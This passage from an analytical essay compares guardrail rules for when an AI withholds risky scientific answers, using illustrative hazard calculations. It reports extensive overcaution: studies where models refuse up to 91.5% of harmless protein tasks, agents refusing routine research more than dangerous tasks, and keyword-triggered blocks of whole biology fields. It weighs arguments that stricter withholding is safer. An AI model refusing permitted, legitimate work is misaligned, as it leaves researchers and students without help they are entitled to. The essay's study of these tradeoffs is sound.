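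With a 1% threshold, a guardrail that uses the cautious estimate rejects the answer for windows longer than about one year, while one that uses the weighted average rejects it for windows longer than about 18 years. The cautious estimate is 15 to 17 times the average at every window in the table, but the difference grows with the window from under 1 percentage point to 59. If the milder theory is true, the risk over thirty years is only 0.3%.

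The result also depends heavily on γ. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.06 would remove the pessimistic theory and lower the cautious estimate for thirty years from 26% to 0.3%.

More evidence could settle which theory is right, but watching one answer for harm provides very little. Each year without harm reduces the odds of the pessimistic theory by about 1%. After thirty such years its weight would still be 3.8%, and it would take about 167 years to fall below 1%. Watching 1,000 similar answers at once would cut that to about two months, if none of them caused harm. This shortcut works for hazards that are present from the start, but not for lung disease that takes decades to appear, because both theories predict two healthy months.

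### Ending the window where forecasts lose their edge

Designers could instead end the window for each kind of harm at the point where forecasts stop beating the base rate. A common measure of this advantage is

skill = 1 − (forecast's Brier score) / (base rate's Brier score)

In Tetlock's study, forecasts about borders had a skill of about 33% at 5 years, 36% at 10 and 12% at 25, so an AI might stop counting harms of that kind soon after 25 years. Setting the cutoff this way bases it on evidence and allows it to differ by subject.

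But skill does not always fall steadily as forecasts look further ahead. The nuclear specialists' skill was about zero at 5 years, 67% at 10 and 50% at 25. It was so low at 5 years because few countries changed status in that time, which made the base rate hard to beat. A rule that ended the window at the first failure would have excluded the useful forecasts at 10 and 25 years.

Rare harms make the test even less reliable. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) notes that when one outcome is much more common than the other, a forecast that never changes can score well. Suppose one answer in a thousand causes harm, and a Predictor flags a tenth of all answers, including 90% of the harmful ones. A guardrail could prevent 90% of the harms by withholding only the flagged answers. Yet the Predictor's skill, measured by the Brier score, would be only about 0.7%, which testers could easily mistake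 for no skill.

When forecasters predict a catastrophe that has never happened, their accuracy score depends mostly on whether it happens during the test. The nuclear specialists scored better than the others on nuclear war because they gave it a lower probability and no war came. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if one had broken out by 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, at 0.85 compared with 0.73 for the others (lower is better).

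Even when forecasts are no more accurate than the base rate, the base rate may be too high to ignore. If one in fifty new insulating fibres has turned out to cause lung disease, a new fibre carries a 2% risk even if nobody can tell whether that particular fibre is harmful. Ignoring harms too far ahead to forecast individually would treat that risk as zero. Designers could use the base rate for those later years, where one is available.

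### Whether ignorance is a reason for care

The main objection to counting harms only as far ahead as people can forecast them is that an AI would then give some answers precisely because nobody understands their later effects. Being unable to forecast a harm doesn't make it less likely, and if the harm might kill millions, people who can't estimate its probability have reason to be careful.

But the same ignorance applies to nearly every answer. Suppose a system has 10,000 answers to release, has no evidence about which are dangerous in the long run, and applies the two theories above to each with the same weights. Every answer then has a cautious estimate of 26% over thirty years, so the guardrail withholds all 10,000. If the weights are right, about 158 of them would have caused harm. The guardrail prevents those harms, but it also withholds the other 9,842 answers, some of which might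 have led to a vaccine or a safer material.

Caution is more useful when current knowledge shows that one answer is riskier than another. Tetlock and colleagues compare long-range forecasters to structural engineers, who can't say when a house will slide down a hill but can say how the risk rises with the slope and the type of soil. Similarly, a chemist may know that a fibre is thin enough to reach the lungs and too durable to dissolve there, without knowing who will fall ill or when. That would be a reason to give this fibre, but not every new material, a forty-year window or a lower threshold.

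The method depends on people knowing which features are dangerous. The stability that helped make chlorofluorocarbons safe coolants also let them last long enough to reach the ozone layer.

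## Which scientific answers each rule withholds

Suppose six people each ask an AI a scientific question: how a plant hormone works, what makes a pathogen spread more easily, how to factor large numbers faster, how to make a cheaper catalyst for producing fertiliser, what makes messages persuasive, and how to build a lighter battery. The AI has a correct and useful answer to each, but each answer could also contribute to a disaster. In this example, the harm event H is a disaster that kills at least 100 people.

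The table gives one possible disaster for each answer. The numbers are illustrations, not estimates of real risks.

| Answer | Possible disaster | Hazard rate | When the hazard applies | Free choices before the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant hormone | An army destroys crops with a chemical based on the hormone | 0.05% a year | From year 15, permanently | 4 |
| Pathogen spread | The user releases an altered pathogen | 0.4% a year | From year 2, permanently | 1 |
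| Factoring | The user breaks the encryption that protects hospitals | 3% a year | First 5 years, until hospitals replace the encryption | 1 |
| Fertiliser catalyst | The user's factory leaks a toxic metal into drinking water | 0.2% a year | Years 25 to 55 | 1 |
| Persuasion | A campaign sets off deadly riots | 1.5% a year | From the start, permanently | 3 |
| Battery | An armed group builds drones with a longer range | 0.04% a year | Years 3 to 15, until a better battery replaces it | 3 |

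The last column includes the user's own decision to use the answer. In the hormone case, a chemist has to develop the weapon, a government has to buy it, a commander has to order its use and a crew has to spray it.

Three of the five rules differ only in their time window, which is one year, twenty years or unlimited. Each withholds an answer if the probability of the disaster within the window is above 1%. As before, that probability is 1 − exp(−Λ), where Λ, the accumulated hazard, is the hazard rate times the number of hazardous years in the window. For the pathogen answer, a twenty-year window contains 18 hazardous years, so Λ is 18 × 0.004 = 0.072 and the probability is 6.9%. For simplicity, these calculations assume that none of the disasters could happen without the answer.

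The directness rule also uses a 1% threshold and has no time limit, but it counts a disaster only if at most one free choice comes before it. The fifth rule discounts expected deaths and expected lives saved with a half-life of twenty years, then withholds the answer if the deaths outnumber the lives saved.

| Answer | Deaths if the disaster happens | Expected deaths, discounted | Expected lives saved, discounted |
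|---|---|---|---|
| Plant hormone | 1,000 | 9 | 400 |
| Pathogen spread | 100,000 | 10,770 | 2,000 |
| Factoring | 200 | 28 | 10 |
| Fertiliser catalyst | 500 | 8 | 3,000 |
| Persuasion | 200 | 87 | 600 |
| Battery | 500 | 2 | 300 |

The third column follows from the hazards above, assuming that a disaster can happen more than once. The lives saved are a further assumption.

### The verdicts

| Answer | 1-year window | 20-year window | No limit | Directness rule | Harm weighed against benefit |
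|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant hormone | Release | Release | **Withhold** | Release | Release |
| Pathogen spread | Release | **Withhold** | **Withhold** | **Withhold** | **Withhold** |
| Factoring | **Withhold** | **Withhold** | **Withhold** | **Withhold** | **Withhold** |
| Fertiliser catalyst | Release | Release | **Withhold** | **Withhold** | Release |
| Persuasion | **Withhold** | **Withhold** | **Withhold** | Release | Release |
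| Battery | Release | Release | Release | Release | Release |

The plant hormone becomes dangerous only in year 15, so a twenty-year window includes five hazardous years, with a total risk of 0.25%. With no time limit, the same small annual risk continues forever, and disaster eventually becomes certain. The AI gives the answer under the directness rule because four choices come before the harm, and under weighing because better crops save far more people than the weapon is expected to kill.

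Under a one-year window, the AI gives the pathogen answer because the user needs two years of laboratory work. It would give the answer even without that delay, because the hazard in a single year is only 0.4%. Every other rule withholds the answer.

The catalyst and persuasion answers show the difference between late harm and indirect harm. The metal takes 25 years to make anyone ill, so the harm falls outside both fixed windows. Only the user's choice comes before the illness, so the directness rule counts it, at a total risk of 5.8%. The riots could start within months, so they fall within every window, but the directness rule excludes them because they depend on a campaigner, on people who spread the messages and on the rioters. Weighing releases both answers because their expected benefits exceed their expected harms.

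All five rules withhold the factoring method and release the battery. The factoring method carries a 3% risk of harm in its first year, one person's choice is enough to cause that harm, and the method has few life-saving uses. The battery's hazard ends after twelve years and totals only 0.48%, so even a rule with an unlimited window releases it.

The one-year window withholds an answer that might lead to 200 deaths in a riot but releases one that might lead to 100,000 deaths in an epidemic, because the rule is based on the probability of a disaster and not its size.

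The gentler directness rule, which halves the probability for each free choice, withholds the same answers here as having no limit. The plant hormone's disaster is certain over an unlimited future, and halving 100% four times leaves 6.25%, which is still enough to withhold the answer.

### How easily the verdicts change

Suppose the hazard from the pathogen answer is 0.04% a year instead of 0.4%. The risk over twenty years falls from 6.9% to 0.7%, so the guardrail releases the answer. Expected deaths fall to about 1,080, fewer than the 2,000 lives saved, so weighing also releases it. The unlimited window and the directness rule still withhold it, because the cumulative risk from a permanent hazard of any size eventually passes 1%. It is easy to be wrong by a factor of ten when estimating the risk of something that has never happened, and here that error decides whether two of the five rules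 release the most dangerous answer.

The directness rule depends less on the hazard rate and more on how designers count choices. If the person who asks about the catalyst sells the design to a factory owner, two choices come before the illness, so the rule allows the answer even though the water is just as toxic.

The way a guardrail measures risk also affects which answers it withholds. Suppose each disaster also has a background hazard of 0.01% a year, and the guardrail uses added log-odds with α at 0.7, as Bengio and colleagues propose. With a twenty-year window, it withholds every answer except the catalyst. The hormone answer adds 0.81 and the battery answer adds 1.23, because each more than doubles a very small risk.

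### What current AI systems withhold from scientists

Developers use none of these five rules for their current chatbots. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). Most of these safeguards work by recognising dangerous subjects and requests.

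Anthropic has changed how strictly it withholds answers. In 2025 its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, "We're trying to really narrowly target the most pernicious." But when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the company blocked almost all biology questions. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the model could significantly help someone developing a biological weapon, and that the company knew the block would frustrate legitimate users. A classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, sends blocked questions to a less capable Claude model.

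In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) gave the model eight sets of medical questions, and it refused a substantial share of the questions in six of them. It declined 17% of questions in the style of American medical licensing exams, 20% of questions about research abstracts and 99.4% of rare-disease cases. Two earlier Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 refused almost none of the questions in the text-only sets. On the licensing questions, 92% of Fable 5's refusals came from the basic science part of the exam, which made up only 45% of the questions it answered.

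When Okonkwo and colleagues removed a sentence about assisting a doctor from the rare-disease questions, the model still refused 91% of those it had refused before. Anthropic's description suggests that a weaker model would answer the refused questions, but they found no sign that one had.

In August 2026, after that study, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Users should now get more help with lab results, symptoms and school biology. But Fable 5 still sends questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, and Anthropic says Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

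*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) is one of two other studies that compare several developers' models. It has 47 protein-design tasks, each written in three similarly worded versions. The protein comes from a human in one version, a dangerous microbe in another, and an organism or toxin under the strictest controls in the third. The 19 models refused between 0% and 91.5% of the harmless human versions. As a check, the researchers also wrote 15 requests that any cautious model should refuse, and three models refused only about 1% of the time.

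In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents, which can open files and run programs, on 61 routine tasks taken from published research. They also wrote 46 tasks that looked ordinary but hid a danger, such as a request to produce a protein that the attached file shows to be a toxin.

| Study | Routine or harmless requests refused | Dangerous requests refused |
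|---|---|---|
| Weidener and colleagues, 19 models | 0% to 91.5% | 1.3% to 100% |
| Wintermute and colleagues, 16 combinations of model and software | 7% to 74% | 1% to 62% |

The dangerous requests in the second study were harder to recognise, so the two right-hand figures aren't directly comparable. In nearly every combination that Wintermute and colleagues tested, the agent refused more of the routine tasks than of the dangerous ones. Combinations that refused more routine tasks also tended to refuse more dangerous ones (correlation 0.91). Most refusals came from the companies' filters before the model had examined the problem, apparently in reaction to words such as "pathogen". Wintermute and colleagues caution that the routine tasks aren't perfectly safe, so refusing one isn't always a mistake.

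More refusals do not necessarily mean better protection. In the study by Weidener and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 33% of the harmless tasks and its successor, Opus 4.7, refused 77%, but both refused every task in the most dangerous group. xAI's Grok 4.20 refused 3% of the harmless tasks and 82% of the most dangerous ones.

### Researchers' complaints

In September 2026, two British researchers asked several models how saponin, a soap-like compound from plants, breaks open human cells. Laboratories use it to remove human DNA from patients' samples so that microbes are easier to detect. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 answered, and so did four open-weight models, which anyone can download. The molecular biologist who wrote the question graded the best two answers at 85%, and one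 of them cost five cents.

This is a single question, and one of the complainants graded the answers. But it shows why refusing alone prevents little harm. The user can get the answer elsewhere, perhaps from a model with weaker safeguards.

Developers have accepted some of the criticism. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says that the company's standard safeguards "can create high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work. In June 2026, Anthropic apologised for a different restriction that users could not see, which applied to using Fable 5 to develop advanced AI models. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune (2026). The company made the restriction visible but warned that users might see more false alarms while it improved the classifiers.

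### A limit made of topics

Anthropic's account of its biology safeguards names topics, without limiting how many years away a harm may be or how many steps may lead to it. It says new risks should not arrive before the scientific benefits, but it sets no deadline. The safeguards also count harm that depends on a malicious user's choice, since they exist to prevent such harm.

A list of topics still implicitly depends on a judgement about distance. Virology is on Anthropic's list because some of it could lead to an epidemic in a few steps. Research on plant hormones could also lead to a weapon, but through too many steps for most people to think of. The biology safeguards would cover the pathogen answer and might also send research-level questions about plant hormones to a weaker model. The answers about factoring, persuasion and batteries are outside their scope.

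*BioTIER*, a set of 542 test questions by Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), makes the topic list more precise with three levels. The narrowest covers subjects that models should refuse to discuss with general users, such as how to obtain dangerous live pathogens. The second covers research with notable potential for misuse, such as general methods of engineering viruses, and suits models that only verified scientists can use. The third covers harmless biology and commonly known facts about risky subjects, which models should never refuse to discuss. A question's level depends on its content, not on a forecast of when harm might follow.

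Actual refusals do vary with causal distance. Before running their tests, Weidener and colleagues ranked eight kinds of task by how directly the result could lead to action. With harmless human proteins, Anthropic's models refused 10% of requests to predict a protein's structure, 84% to design an enzyme and 100% to make a protein more stable. The ranking matched the refusal rates closely (a correlation of 0.98), though some tasks in the middle were out of order. With proteins from dangerous microbes, the same models refused 35% of requests for data-analysis code and every request of the other seven kinds. The models seem to treat design as closer to harm than analysis, even though the published descriptions contain no such rule.

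Companies' general safety thresholds are also vague about time. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, quote Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks, which refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale" without saying over what period. They propose converting such thresholds into expected harm per year:

expected harm = number of attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

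If 50 groups a year try an attack, each has a 2% chance of success, and each success costs $10 million, the expected harm is $10 million a year. The AI's contribution is this figure minus the expected harm without AI. This method makes companies' thresholds comparable, but it doesn't specify which year to use. The plant hormone adds no expected deaths in year 1 and 0.5 in year 20. Anterola and colleagues also conclude that the evidence on biological risk is too thin to support any number.

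### Giving less detail

A model can withhold part of an answer instead of refusing altogether. In 2025, OpenAI introduced a training method called "safe-completions" with GPT-5. Earlier models mainly learned to decide whether a request was acceptable, then either answered in full or refused. The new training scores the answer rather than the user's apparent intention, rewarding helpfulness but reducing the reward if the answer contains harmful material. When a question has both good and bad uses, the model can explain the general principle, leave out the steps that would make it easy to act on, and suggest a safer alternative.

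Leaving out detail can make harm less likely or only delay it, and a guardrail with a fixed window treats the two the same. If a general answer about pathogens cuts the yearly hazard to a tenth, the risk within twenty years is 0.7%, and the guardrail releases the answer. If it instead leaves the hazard unchanged but adds sixteen years of laboratory work, only two hazardous years fall inside the window, the risk is 0.8%, and the guardrail still releases the answer. The first answer prevents nine-tenths of the expected deaths, while the second postpones them, which helps only if people use the extra years to prepare.

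If the window is unlimited, neither version passes, because both leave a permanent hazard. Designers who want to allow partial answers therefore need a fixed window, a discount or a way to count benefits.

As with the two halves of a recipe, the guardrail has to check each partial answer together with the earlier ones.

### Access for verified researchers

Developers can reserve the full answer for people they have checked. In 2025, Anthropic exempted some users from its classifiers after examining their organisation's legitimacy, compliance with its policies and information security. It later set up a Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes two versions of one model. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone but sends life sciences research questions to weaker models, while Mythos 5.1 answers them for verified scientists. When Anthropic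 announced them, only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1.

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out similar conditions. An organisation must prove its identity, describe its research and have someone responsible for detecting misuse by its staff. It must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. Approved uses include vaccine development, diagnostics and supervised teaching. OpenAI also has a specialised model for these users, and *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) says eligible organisations anywhere in the world have been able to apply since September.

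Verification lowers the hazard rate because fewer of the people who receive the answer want to misuse it. Anterola and colleagues multiply the hazard rate by 1 for a model open to the public, by less than 1 for restricted access, and possibly by more than 1 for a model that anyone can download and modify. With a twenty-year window, the guardrail would release the pathogen answer only if verification removed at least 86% of the hazard (a multiplier below about 0.14). Verification makes no difference with a one-year window, because the guardrail releases the answer to everyone, or with no limit, because even 1% of a permanent hazard eventually passes the threshold.

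Verifying that someone is a scientist does not show what they intend to do. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases, published by Anthropic in September 2026, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Verification also excludes harmless people who lack the right credentials, such as an amateur or a student whose university has not applied for it.

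### Delayed release

A third option is to delay the answer. This suits the factoring method, which is dangerous only until hospitals replace their encryption. If the AI told the people who maintain the encryption first and the public five years later, the danger might be almost gone by the time an attacker could read the answer. A guardrail could then release the answer under any of the windows.

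Waiting helps less with the pathogen answer. Its hazard is permanent, so waiting helps only if defences improve in the meantime. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes an attempt to improve them by giving trusted developers of biological defences early access to its specialised model. If five years of preparation cut the hazard to a tenth, the twenty-year risk would fall below 1%, and the guardrail could release the answer.

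Designers have to start the twenty-year window when the AI releases the answer, not when the user asks for it. Otherwise, the AI could hold the pathogen answer for eighteen years and then release it. The user would need two more years in the laboratory, so all the danger would fall after the window closed.

A developer can also delay the release of a whole model. Anthropic says it could have held Fable 5 back until its biology classifier was more precise, but that this would have made all users wait weeks or months. It instead released the model early and blocked most biology, so the delay mainly affected biologists.

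### What mistakes cost

A guardrail can release an answer that leads to deaths, or withhold one that would have saved lives. The table adds up both kinds of loss for each rule across the six invented answers. The last column gives the total if the pathogen hazard is a tenth as large.

| Rule | Expected deaths from released answers | Expected lives lost by withholding | Total | Total with the lower pathogen hazard |
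|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-year window | 10,790 | 610 | 11,400 | 1,710 |
| 20-year window | 18 | 2,610 | 2,630 | 1,710 |
| No limit | 2 | 6,010 | 6,010 | 6,010 |
| Directness rule | 97 | 5,010 | 5,110 | 5,110 |
| Harm weighed against benefit | 105 | 2,010 | 2,110 | 1,190 |

Weighing has the lowest total by design, because its decisions are based on the same figures that the table adds up, so the comparison between the other rules is more informative. With the original pathogen hazard, the one-year window is the worst rule because of one enormous mistake. With the lower hazard, the one-year window ties for second place, and having no limit is worst because it withholds nearly everything useful.

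Designers who are unsure which hazard is right may prefer the stricter rule. In the table, 10,000 deaths count as ten thousand times as bad as one, but an epidemic could also disable hospitals and governments, and nobody can recall a pathogen once it has spread. A wrongly withheld answer usually does less lasting damage, since the user can try again or the developer can correct the filter, as Anthropic did in August. Anthropic makes this argument for blocking harmless questions that are close to dangerous ones.

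The argument is weaker when the filter blocks many harmless questions to stop one attack. Suppose that 10 of every million biology questions come from people planning an attack, and that a filter refuses 60% of their questions and 20% of everyone else's. It refuses about 200,000 harmless questions to stop six dangerous ones, or about 33,000 for each. That could be worthwhile if answering any of the six might have led to a pandemic, but not if the attackers can get the same information from another model.

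Researchers also lose more from withheld answers as models improve. In laboratory tests that Anthropic commissioned, nearly half of the proteins that Mythos 5.1 designed attached to their targets, compared with a typical rate of 10% to 15%. Designing such proteins is an early step towards many drugs. At those rates, a laboratory needs to test about two designs to find one that attaches, instead of seven to ten. Scientists outside the verification programme have to use a weaker model for this work.

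A rule that counts every late and indirect harm is especially likely to withhold basic research, because basic research has many uses and each one adds to the total chance of disaster. Suppose a discovery has 200 possible uses, each with a 0.01% chance of causing a disaster and a 5% chance of saving lives. The chance of at least one disaster is about 2%, so a rule that allows at most a 1% chance withholds the discovery, although ten of its uses should save lives. The same rule releases a narrow technical answer with a single use and a 0.5% chance of disaster.

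This loss is hard to see, because nobody can name the patients whom an abandoned line of research would have cured. Economists can estimate the average value of research, but not what a particular answer about a plant hormone is worth. Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers calculated in 2020 that, even on very conservative assumptions, each dollar spent on research and development returns at least about four dollars to society. Their estimate suggests that a guardrail which counts distant harms in full but assigns no value to distant benefits will withhold too much basic science.
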